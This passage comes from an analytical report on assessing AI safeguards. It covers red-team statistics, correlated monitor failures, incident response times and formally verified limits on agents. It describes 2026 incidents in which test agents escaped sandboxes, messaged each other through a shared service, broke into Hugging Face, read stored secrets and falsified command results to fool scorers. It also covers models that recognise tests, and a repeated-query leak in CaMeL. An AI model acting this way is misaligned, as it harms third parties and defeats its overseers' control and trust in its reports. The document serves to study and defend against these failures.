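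### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n limit assumes that future attempts resemble the trials and do not influence one another. Suppose 3,000 people attack a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the first success comes on the 1,000th attempt. If that person publishes the method and the developer does nothing, the remaining 2,000 could all succeed. The overall failure rate would then be 67%, even though none of the first 999 attempts succeeded.

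Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this by letting the red team learn over months, search the internet for new methods, and continue after release. This is better than a fixed list of prompts, but a red team is much smaller than the public. If the red team needs 60 days, the real delay may still be shorter, because only one member of the public has to find a faster way.

Once a developer fixes a weakness, earlier trials are evidence about a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testing can restore confidence only if the repaired system runs for a long time.

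Each round of repairs tends to bring a smaller improvement than the last, because testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

### Use that differs from the test

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. In the earlier example, each safeguard failed an average of 5% of the time against a mix of 90 beginners and 10 skilled attackers. If half the attackers were skilled, the same safeguards would each fail an average of 21% of the time.

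The choice of test requests can matter even more. Karne wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, changing the wording but not the intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model from Google, answered 12 of them in one version, 71 in another and 340 in the third. A developer that tested only the first version would report a failure rate of 2%, while one that tested only the third would report 53%. Each figure would be accurate for its own test, but neither could serve as a forecast without evidence of how real attackers write.

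### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always refuses when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 trials without a failure would then give evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use would be about 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognised every test, the trials would provide no information about real use.

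Clymer and colleagues treat this as a claim that the developer has to defend. They argue that their example is safe from deliberate deception because a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices cause harm, and because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second reason relies on research from 2024, so a developer would need new evidence for a current model.

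The first reason is plausible for misuse, but it doesn't apply to loss of control, where the concern is the model's own goals. It also doesn't cover a model that has no hidden goals but has learned to refuse requests that look like familiar test questions. Uuk and colleagues disagree with Huang, Zhang and colleagues about how much models know about their circumstances, so an assessor should ask for signs that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, such as similar refusal rates for comparable requests.

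### Layers that fail together

Developers often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding another. The estimate of 0.0005 serious attacks a year for the programming assistant assumed that the refusal and the classifier fail independently, so that only 0.25% of attempts get past both.

Now suppose the classifier misses half of what gets past the refusal:

100 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

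The risk is ten times as high, and separate tests of the two safeguards might not reveal it. If each fails on 5% of attempts, both could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 5% of attempts. If they failed together on 5%, the classifier would stop nothing that the refusal had missed, and the risk would be 0.01 a year.

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. The best-known experiment on the subject is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers had proposed making critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and using the majority output. They assumed in their calculations that the versions would fail independently.

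Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a simplified anti-missile program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 126 tests would have had shared failures. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

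The students had not copied one another, and programs from different universities often failed on the same test. Some students had made the same mistake in reasoning. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a line.

Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had already acknowledged that the programs were short, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that there was only one programming problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method doesn't work. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

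Safeguards can fail together even if they have no flaw in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, cites a proof by Eckhardt and Lee that this can happen just because some cases are harder than others. The mix of beginners and skilled attackers described earlier is an example.

Buying the second safeguard from another company may not help much either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites research in which language models from different companies usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

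Karne found shared failures in AI safeguards by testing seven monitors on the three versions of the 647 requests. Four monitors read the text of a request, and three read the internal activity of Gemma, the protected model. In the version that Gemma answered most often, the best monitor caught 55% of the requests Gemma answered and the worst caught 4%. All seven were better at catching requests that Gemma refused, where a catch adds no protection. It is therefore realistic to assume that a classifier misses half of the requests the model answers, since even the best monitor missed 45%.

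Combining monitors helped little. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused in one version but answered in another:

- the best single monitor let 153 of them through;
- the best pair let 108 through, but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests instead of 1%;
- the best single monitor let 116 through when it was also allowed to flag 1.8%;
- all seven together let 184 through when they had to stay within the 1% limit.

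Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. No attacker had adapted to these monitors, so the overlap came from the monitors and the model having similar weaknesses. The study is limited because all seven monitors judged the request before the model answered. An output classifier might catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless.

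A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the safeguards together. To show with 95% confidence that the refusal and the classifier fail together on less than 0.25% of attempts, it needs about 1,200 trials of the combined system without a joint failure, however closely their failures are related. This method stops working when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, even though the joint failure rate would be about 1,000 times what independence implies.

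### What this kind of evidence is good for

Probabilistic evidence is still useful. In the table of testing times, a threshold of one serious attack in 100 years needed only 300 clean trials, and many harms from AI systems are mild enough for a threshold like that. The limit on what tests can show depends on the system, on the evidence that people can collect about it and on how much testing they can pay for. Readers often cite Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading in their 2011 article.

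A safeguard that an attacker can eventually defeat may still prevent harm. In the invented example with novices, tripling the time they needed cut the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.14, because most of them gave up first. Delay works best against people with little time or money. A state intelligence agency can keep trying for longer, so a developer should not use results for novices to support a claim about states.

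Overlapping safeguards also have some value. A classifier that misses half of the requests that the model fails to refuse still stops the other half. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs improve reliability, though by much less than if they failed independently. Tests can also reveal a shared weakness in time to repair it. After Karne retrained one classifier on requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%.

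Where the evidence is uncertain, a developer can make cautious assumptions, such as that the classifier misses everything that gets past the refusal. If the estimated risk is still below the threshold, the dependence between those two safeguards doesn't affect the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. Cautious assumptions also can't make up for a scenario missing from the risk model.

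An assessor could apply this to typical claims as follows:

| Claim | What tests can do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts by novices will get past the safeguards in the coming month | Support it, given about 300 clean and realistic trials of the whole system and continued testing after release |
| The new classifier catches more than the old one | Support it for the requests tested, if both face the same ones |
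| An attacker will need at least 60 days | Support it provisionally, until someone finds a faster method |
| Fewer than 1 in a million attempts will succeed | Support it only for attempts that a computer can reproduce faithfully and grade correctly |
| Two safeguards fail independently | Disprove it if they often fail together, but not establish it for very rare failures |
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | Disprove it with one success, but never prove it |
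| The model will not try to escape human control | Reveal warning signs, but not give a failure rate for real use if the model might recognise the tests |

When tests cannot support the claim that a system meets its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see only three honest options: to use the system with limited confidence, to set a less demanding requirement, or not to use the system. They regard lowering the requirement as a social and political decision.

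## Judging safeguards that act after something has gone wrong

When tests cannot show that a safeguard fails rarely enough, a developer may argue that some failures are tolerable because staff will notice them and step in. The estimate for the programming assistant relied on the assumption that staff stop 80% of the misuse that gets past the refusal and the classifier. To judge such a claim, an assessor has to compare how quickly staff can respond with how quickly the harm occurs.

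### The response-time test

A reactive safeguard prevents a harm only if:

detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm

Timing starts when the harmful activity begins, which may be long before any alarm. Response time runs from the alarm until the activity stops, including the time staff spend working out what the alarm means.

Suppose detection takes 2 hours on average and follows an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of noticing the activity in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. If the response takes *r* hours and the harm becomes irreversible after *h* hours, the chance of stopping it in time is:

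P = 1 − e^(−(h − r)/2) if h > r, and 0 otherwise

| Response time | Harm irreversible after 1 hour | Harm irreversible after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 39% | 99.3% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 99.1% |
| 5.5 hours | 0% | 89% |

The same monitoring can therefore protect well against a slow harm but poorly against a fast one. Even with an instant response, the developer would have to cut the average detection time to about 13 minutes to catch 99% of the one-hour harms.

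These figures also assume that staff eventually notice every event. If they never notice 20% of events, the best figure in the table falls from 99.3% to 79%.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, recommends a cautious version of the test. The assessor compares the shortest observed time to harm with alert and stop times measured under a realistic workload, with many agents running at once.

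### What the assessor checks

Monitoring can detect only what the logs record, so the assessor should ask which systems they cover, how long the developer keeps them, and whether an AI agent could alter them.

Developers can measure missed alarms by planting harmful activity and counting how much of it the monitoring catches. False alarms matter too, because they use up the responders' time. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 agent runs exceed their permitted limits, and the monitoring flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to examine, staff would need about 36 hours to examine them all.

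Somebody on duty also needs the authority to stop a run, at any hour and without asking the team that owns it. The developer should decide in advance what happens when the responders can't tell whether an alarm is real. If the run continues by default, every hour of uncertainty adds to the response time.

Whether a harm is reversible depends on what the agent did. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup and replace a stolen password, but they can't recall private data that someone has already copied.

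A rehearsal tests all of this together. The developer plants an alarm without warning the responders, times how long they take to stop the activity, and then checks that it has actually stopped.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real computer systems that they had no permission to enter.

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, and intended each agent to work alone. The agents could install software through an internal service that they all shared. They misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI lists several earlier signals in its technical report on the incident:

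| Date | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The significance of this was not apparent to those who led the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service | They took the service offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
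| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The first signal came about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the second two weeks before. Both were detected early enough, but nobody stopped the activity. The repairs in early July closed the routes the responders knew about, but agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed.

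Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight does make scattered signals look clearer than they were, but the responders needed little of it to see a reason to stop, because on 27 June they already knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network.

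The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. Between the alarm and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running code in one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the main family of models involved, but later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

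Monitoring worked at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connections between several of them revealed the attack. Its staff fixed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, all before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

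The response also ran into a problem that a rehearsal could have revealed. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead had to run an openly available model on the company's own computers.

Monitoring was probably not the only reason the attack ended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine. So activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

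Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. More elaborate falsifications would have been harder to find, so Wijk and colleagues can't rule them out.

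OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. An assessor would need to know whether the monitors received the same records as the investigators.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and worked on its premises for six days. Their scope excluded how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI investigated the incident. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why staff let the test continue on 27 June. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

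The incident also does not show how well the safeguards on OpenAI's public products work, because the company had left several of them out of the tests. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous requests, for example, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, and that another model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for. The incident is better evidence about the isolation and monitoring of OpenAI's research systems, because those were in use at the time.

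### The configuration errors at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's agents defeated a boundary that staff had tried to enforce. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the boundary was missing because someone had configured the test environment wrongly. Raftari compares the cases using company statements and press reports:

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | A simulation without internet access | A closed test environment |
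| Error | An outside company's test environment had a live internet connection | The test environment had a live internet connection |
| Warning signs | Models met real systems where their instructions described simulated ones | A fictional target had the same name as a real company |
| Time to recognition | Up to eight months for an incident in January, which Anthropic disclosed in September | About two months from the tests in May to a notification in late July |
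| Response | Anthropic paused some tests, then added checks before each test and classifiers that block suspicious actions | Google says its model stopped by itself in all three cases and that the affected organisations were notified |
| What a later review missed | A fourth incident | Unknown, because Raftari found no public technical report |

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Its company-wide review covered 141,006 test sessions but left some out, one of which contained a fourth incident. An assessor who receives a review with no further findings should therefore ask how many sessions exist and how many the reviewers searched.

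Raftari reports that one of Anthropic's models mistook a real organisation's systems for part of the exercise, while another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Google's model, Gemini, stopped only after it had entered the real systems. Stopping at that point limits the damage but does not prevent the intrusion.

One of Anthropic's models also published a malicious software package in a public library. Staff can remove such a package from the library, but not from the computers of people who have already installed it. The number of people affected can therefore keep growing after the agent has stopped.

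### Proposals for continuous assurance

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down before they act. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when this monitoring finds worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under this rule, their default would have been to pause it.

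OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, which is enough time if the whole response takes an hour. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitoring's developers had never seen. An earlier alarm would also have achieved nothing if staff had treated it like the one on 27 June.

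Raftari proposes a broader method, the Proactive Agent Security Assurance Cycle. Its main steps are:

1. Before a run, staff list the permitted targets and actions in a form that a program can enforce. They also test whether the environment matches its description, for example whether it really has no internet connection.
2. During the run, a control outside the agent's reach checks each important action against the list.
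3. Monitoring looks for warning signs across all runs, including repeated failure, attempts to get past limits, communication between runs and gaps in the monitoring itself.
4. A program turns these signs into a probability that an agent will soon cross a boundary. Above one threshold it pauses the run for review, and above a higher one it ends all related runs.
5. After an incident, work resumes only when tests show that the repair has dealt with the cause.

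The first step would probably have exposed the errors at Anthropic and Google, since a simple connection test can reveal an open route to the internet. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where agents found routes that staff did not know about. The stop conditions might have helped more there. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Repeated failure was therefore a useful warning sign, and an agent with a permitted way to give up might have caused less trouble.

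Raftari designed the method around these incidents, so its fit with them is not independent evidence that it works. The paper states that nobody has validated the framework empirically or calibrated its risk model. It proposes experiments, including one that compares how quickly fixed stop thresholds and staff discretion contain a problem. Setting the thresholds could be difficult because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, and a program that stopped every such attempt would make the test useless.

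Raftari's scoring also needs work. It multiplies the probability of a boundary crossing by its impact and by the expected time until staff contain it. This suits a harm that grows steadily, such as ongoing data theft, but if a harm is complete after one hour, containing it after ten hours is no worse than after two.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that keeps updating its risk estimates while an AI system is in use. The model predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far the real behaviour differs. It then infers whether the data, the hardware or the AI model best explains the difference, and revises its estimates. If the estimated risk rises too far, it can change or restrict how the system uses those components.

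A much simpler calculation shows why updating helps. In the earlier monitoring example, 1 run in 1,000 strayed outside its limits. After an alarm, the probability that a run had strayed was about 8%, because only 9 of 109 alarms were true. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 89%. Two alarms that would each probably be false on their own can therefore justify stopping a run when someone puts them together. At OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May.

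CENTRY's basic version does not separately account for human oversight, outside tools or interactions between AI systems, although Banerjee and Raju say that users could add them. These omissions would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents cooperated through a shared tool. If misbehaviour continues for weeks, a model that learns from experience might also start to treat it as normal. CENTRY tracks slow changes in risk separately from short-term behaviour, which may reduce this problem.

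Banerjee and Raju support the model with proofs and an illustrative example. Some of the proofs cover detection delay and false alarms, which the response-time test requires, but all of them hold only under stated assumptions. An assessor would still need trials on realistic incidents to find out whether those assumptions hold and how much CENTRY misses.

### When the first failure is too late

People can learn from a failure if its consequences are limited and they make the necessary changes before a worse one happens. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators uses the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but adds that it might be the last one we get. This is a personal opinion that nobody can check in advance, but it points to a weakness in any plan to improve safeguards after each incident, because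 such a plan assumes that smaller failures will come first.

Learning from failure cannot be the main safeguard against a harm if a single occurrence would exceed the risk threshold and nobody could stop or reverse it in time. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen could be such a harm. If a model gives an attacker a workable protocol, the developer can close the account within minutes but cannot take the text back. The attacker may still need weeks of laboratory work, so police could have time to intervene if someone warns them. Once the pathogen is spreading, fixing the model will not help the people already infected.

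Permanent loss of control over an AI system is another example, and the system might also interfere with the response. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. For such scenarios, an assessor should calculate the risk as if monitoring and shutdown would fail, and ask what prevents the first event.

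## Fixed limits on what an AI system can do

One way to prevent the first event is to remove the means of causing it. A language model only produces text, and ordinary software has to turn that text into actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Developers can prove properties of this software without verifying the model.

Since the 1970s, computer security engineers have put fixed limits on untrusted software with a reference monitor, a small trusted program that checks every request from the software before the computer carries it out. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose treating the language model as the untrusted software, because it receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore write a document that imitates an instruction. Training can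 make a model better at spotting imitations, but it can't guarantee that the model will spot every one. Bhattarai and Vu only sketch a proof of this, and they don't claim that attackers will break every system.

### The parts of an enforced limit

An enforced limit needs:

- a finite list of permitted actions, such as "read a file", each with defined inputs;
- a checker outside the model, which applies fixed rules to each proposed action and contains no language model that a clever text could persuade;
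- complete coverage, so that every route from the model to the outside world passes through the checker;
- a safe state, which the system enters if the checker fails or can't interpret the model's output.

According to Bhattarai and Vu, if the checker is correct and its coverage is complete, no sequence of model outputs can make the system carry out a forbidden action. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a similar theorem, which assumes that the checker controls every physical route and that no action has side effects missing from its description. These proofs are short because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions, and the hard part is making those assumptions true.

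Complete coverage is especially easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example from CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that would leak private data. An attacker plants an instruction to send an email only if a customer's bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL blocks the email because sending it would reveal something about the balance. But CaMeL runs inside an ordinary, untracked loop that tries again after a block. Whether CaMeL blocked an attempt reveals a yes-or-no fact about the balance, so an attacker who can repeat the trick with different amounts could work out the full balance.

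Enforced limits also need a different kind of evidence than trained behaviour does. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), the model chooses from a list that excludes actions the user isn't permitted to take. The evaluation checks this limit by testing the software's structure, and uses repeated trials only for safeguards that depend on the model's output.

### An agent with one repository

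Suppose a company wants an agent to edit the code in one repository, a folder of program files, and to do nothing else. It permits three actions: read a file, write a file, and stop. The agent has no internet connection and no other tools. The company wants to establish this property:

*For every possible sequence of model outputs, the agent reads and writes only files in the repository and causes no other effect.*

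The software handles each output as follows:

1. It tries to interpret the output as one of the three actions. If it can't, it does nothing.
2. For a read or a write, it works out which file the path really leads to.
3. If the file is in the repository, it carries out the action. Otherwise it refuses.
4. If an error occurs at any point, it ends the run.

The proof is by induction on the number of outputs. Before the first output, the agent has not touched any file, so the property holds. Assume that it holds after some number of outputs. The next output either has no effect, ends the run, or leads to a read or write inside the repository. The property still holds in each case, so it holds after any number of outputs. The argument doesn't depend on how the company trained the model, what the model is trying to do or how capable it is.

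The second step in the list matters because a path can be misleading. The path `/work/repo/../payroll` begins with the repository's folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to the payroll folder. Software that compared only the beginning of the path would allow it.

The property leaves several kinds of harm uncovered:

- The agent could write a program that deletes customer data. It can't run the program, but a colleague might.
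- Many companies have a server that automatically builds and tests new code. If the server's settings are in the repository, the agent could change them so that the server runs harmful commands.
- The agent could ruin good code. A history of earlier versions helps only if the agent can't alter it, and some tools keep that history in the same folder.
- The agent could write a comment that persuades a reviewer to accept a dangerous change.
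- A fault in the operating system or the hardware could let the agent out.

The company can deal with some of these problems by adding rules, such as one that bars the agent from changing the server's settings or the version history. For harmful code, it would probably rely on human reviewers, who are a probabilistic safeguard because they miss some of it. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that the system will not carry out actions its policy forbids, and they leave harm through permitted actions to other safeguards.

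### Containment Verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) produced a machine-checked proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The framework passes a model's outputs to tools and returns the results. They used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about the code.

Their specification lets the agent read only files under a set workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

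The Dafny code represents the AI model as a procedure with no body. The procedure returns one of four kinds of action, and the verifier has no information about how it chooses. The verifier must therefore prove that the rules hold for every action of those kinds, including the ones a hostile model would pick. Programmers call this "havoc" semantics.

The proof links three descriptions of the system: an abstract specification that contains the rules, an operational model of how PocketFlow moves from one step to the next, and executable code. Dafny checked both links.

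The first link shows that the operational model never does anything the specification forbids. The model and the specification must start in matching states. From any pair of matching states, whatever action the AI returns, each step of the model must correspond to a step in the specification with the same action, a matching outside effect and a matching new state. If the specification's step obeys the rules, the model's step must obey them too. By induction, the result holds for runs of any length.

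For the second link, Moon and Varshney wrote a contract for each procedure in the runnable code, stating what the procedure must guarantee. Dafny checked that the code fulfils these contracts and so behaves as the operational model describes. Dafny's compiler then translated the code into Python.

The resulting theorem can be written with a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), which is true when a step obeys the rules. Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* the AI's action, *e* the outside effect and *s′* the state afterwards. For every sequence of actions *a₀*, *a₁*, *a₂*, … that the AI could return:

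Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i

When the framework refuses an action, the step counts as one with no outside effect.

Moon and Varshney had language models write most of the specification and the proofs. A model that could see the code might simply describe what the code already did and call that the safety rule, so they hid the code while the model wrote the rules. They also required each specification to pass three tests:

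- it had to be valid Dafny;
- the proof had to fail once they removed its essential content;
- the proof had to fail once a language model had planted a plausible mistake in it.

The researchers tried the method on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Across four runs, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent. When they fed the translated Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

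For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the language model see the code. For the document agent, the model then wrote a rule that every tool call must be on the approved list. But the agent recorded the documents it read in a different list, so the list of tool calls was always empty and the rule was always true. The specification passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted a proof that gave no protection against reading a forbidden document. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to catch rules that are true only because they apply to nothing.

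The theorem protects a real system only under certain runtime assumptions:

- Every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface. If the agent can open a file in some other way, the theorem doesn't cover it.
- The unverified code that turns the model's text into an action always produces an action of one of the four kinds.
- Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly.
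- The rules express what the owner wants.

The last assumption can fail because of a small detail. The published rule for files requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. A plain comparison would accept `/work/repo/../payroll`, which leads outside that folder, unless other code resolved the path first. Dafny would still verify the code because it would meet the specification.

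The proof also leaves out timing, hardware faults and programs that run at the same time. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, though they note that sandboxes fail too. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Copy Fail, which for nearly ten years had let Linux users gain extra privileges.

The study shows that the method works for a small framework with four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney leave larger commercial frameworks to future research, and the study doesn't show how much useful work an agent could do under the rules.

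### Agents that run commands

A short list of actions is too restrictive for many programming agents, which need to run commands on a computer. One command can start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts several websites. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the list includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as good as the limits on that command line.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its internet requests. It records what the command does, translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and compares them with a policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests; otherwise, it discards both.

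Tether also tracks where data has been. In one example, an agent may read a private list of servers but may not send it to an outside website. The agent uploads a harmless report, which Tether allows. The agent then copies the server list into the report and gives the same upload command. Tether blocks the second upload because it has now marked the report as private.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs, to prove several properties of the policy checker. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override an existing refusal, and a refused action leaves the checker's records unchanged. They tested, but did not prove, whether Tether translates commands into actions correctly, using automatically generated chains of file operations whose correct results they knew.

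Tether was then tested on two sets of programming tasks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless runs in total. Among the runs within its scope, Tether blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. This is good evidence, but the claim about blocking attacks is still partly statistical. Even if all 344 attacks were within scope, blocking all of them would support only a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.9% on the failure rate, and only for similar attacks.

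Tether's scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as writing bad code into a file that the agent may edit. It also excludes actions through services that Tether can't trace, such as databases. Tether can detect and block contact with those services, but this would also block legitimate uses.

### Design rules that need no probabilities

Limits on permissions belong to a larger family of engineering methods that reduce risk without anyone having to estimate it. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment is impractical for many systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the harmful events or say how likely they are. They recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and military planning. Several of them would suit the repository agent:

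| Strategy | What it means | Use for the repository agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe design | A fault puts the system into a safe condition | If the checker crashes, the agent loses access to all files |
| Firebreak | A gap stops damage from spreading | The agent's computer has no connection to the one with customer data |
| Safety margin | The system is stronger than it needs to be | The agent may change 50 files a day, although reviewers could check 100 |
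| Layered defence | Several barriers stand in the way of a threat | A sandbox surrounds the checker |
| Denying options | An adversary has fewer possible moves | The agent has no action for sending messages |
| Dispersed storage | Copies exist in several places | The agent can't reach the backup |

A firebreak limits the damage from unlisted scenarios as well as listed ones, so it is useful when a risk model has gaps. But a safeguard can be non-probabilistic without being guaranteed to work. The catalogue also includes anomaly detection and bluffing, which can easily fail.

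Gutfraind and Bier suggest choosing among the strategies by considering how much harm a failure would do, what resources the project has, and whether it faces adversaries. A simple internal reporting tool may need only access controls and a fail-safe design. A complex system exposed to attackers would justify monitoring, an incident team and special measures against adversaries.

There is little evidence on how well the catalogue works for AI. Gutfraind and Bier cite one project that used it to look for ways to reduce false statements by a language model. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. These figures suggest that the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but they don't measure any reduction in risk. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems can introduce new kinds of failure,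 as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulate.

*SoK*, a 2026 paper by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies similar ideas to critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and hospitals. It recommends "bounded deployment" as the default for AI systems whose actions could be dangerous or irreversible. Under this approach, the operator limits what the system may do, what it connects to and how far the effects of a mistake can spread. For example, an AI assistant in an electricity control room might read sensor data and suggest actions, while separate equipment carries them out only after a person approves.

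Choosing a safe state is harder in such settings than for the repository agent because stopping can itself cause harm. A hospital or a power grid has to keep running, so its operators need a fallback that is safe even when some equipment has failed. Thapa and colleagues want developers to specify what each AI component may observe, recommend and change, and which fallback states remain safe. They list this as a problem for future research and don't report tests of a working system.

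Their own example also shows how a person's actions can cause harm that the boundary stops the AI system from causing directly. An attacker tampers with a document that a control-room assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation. The assistant has only given advice, which is all its permissions allow.

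### What the limits cost

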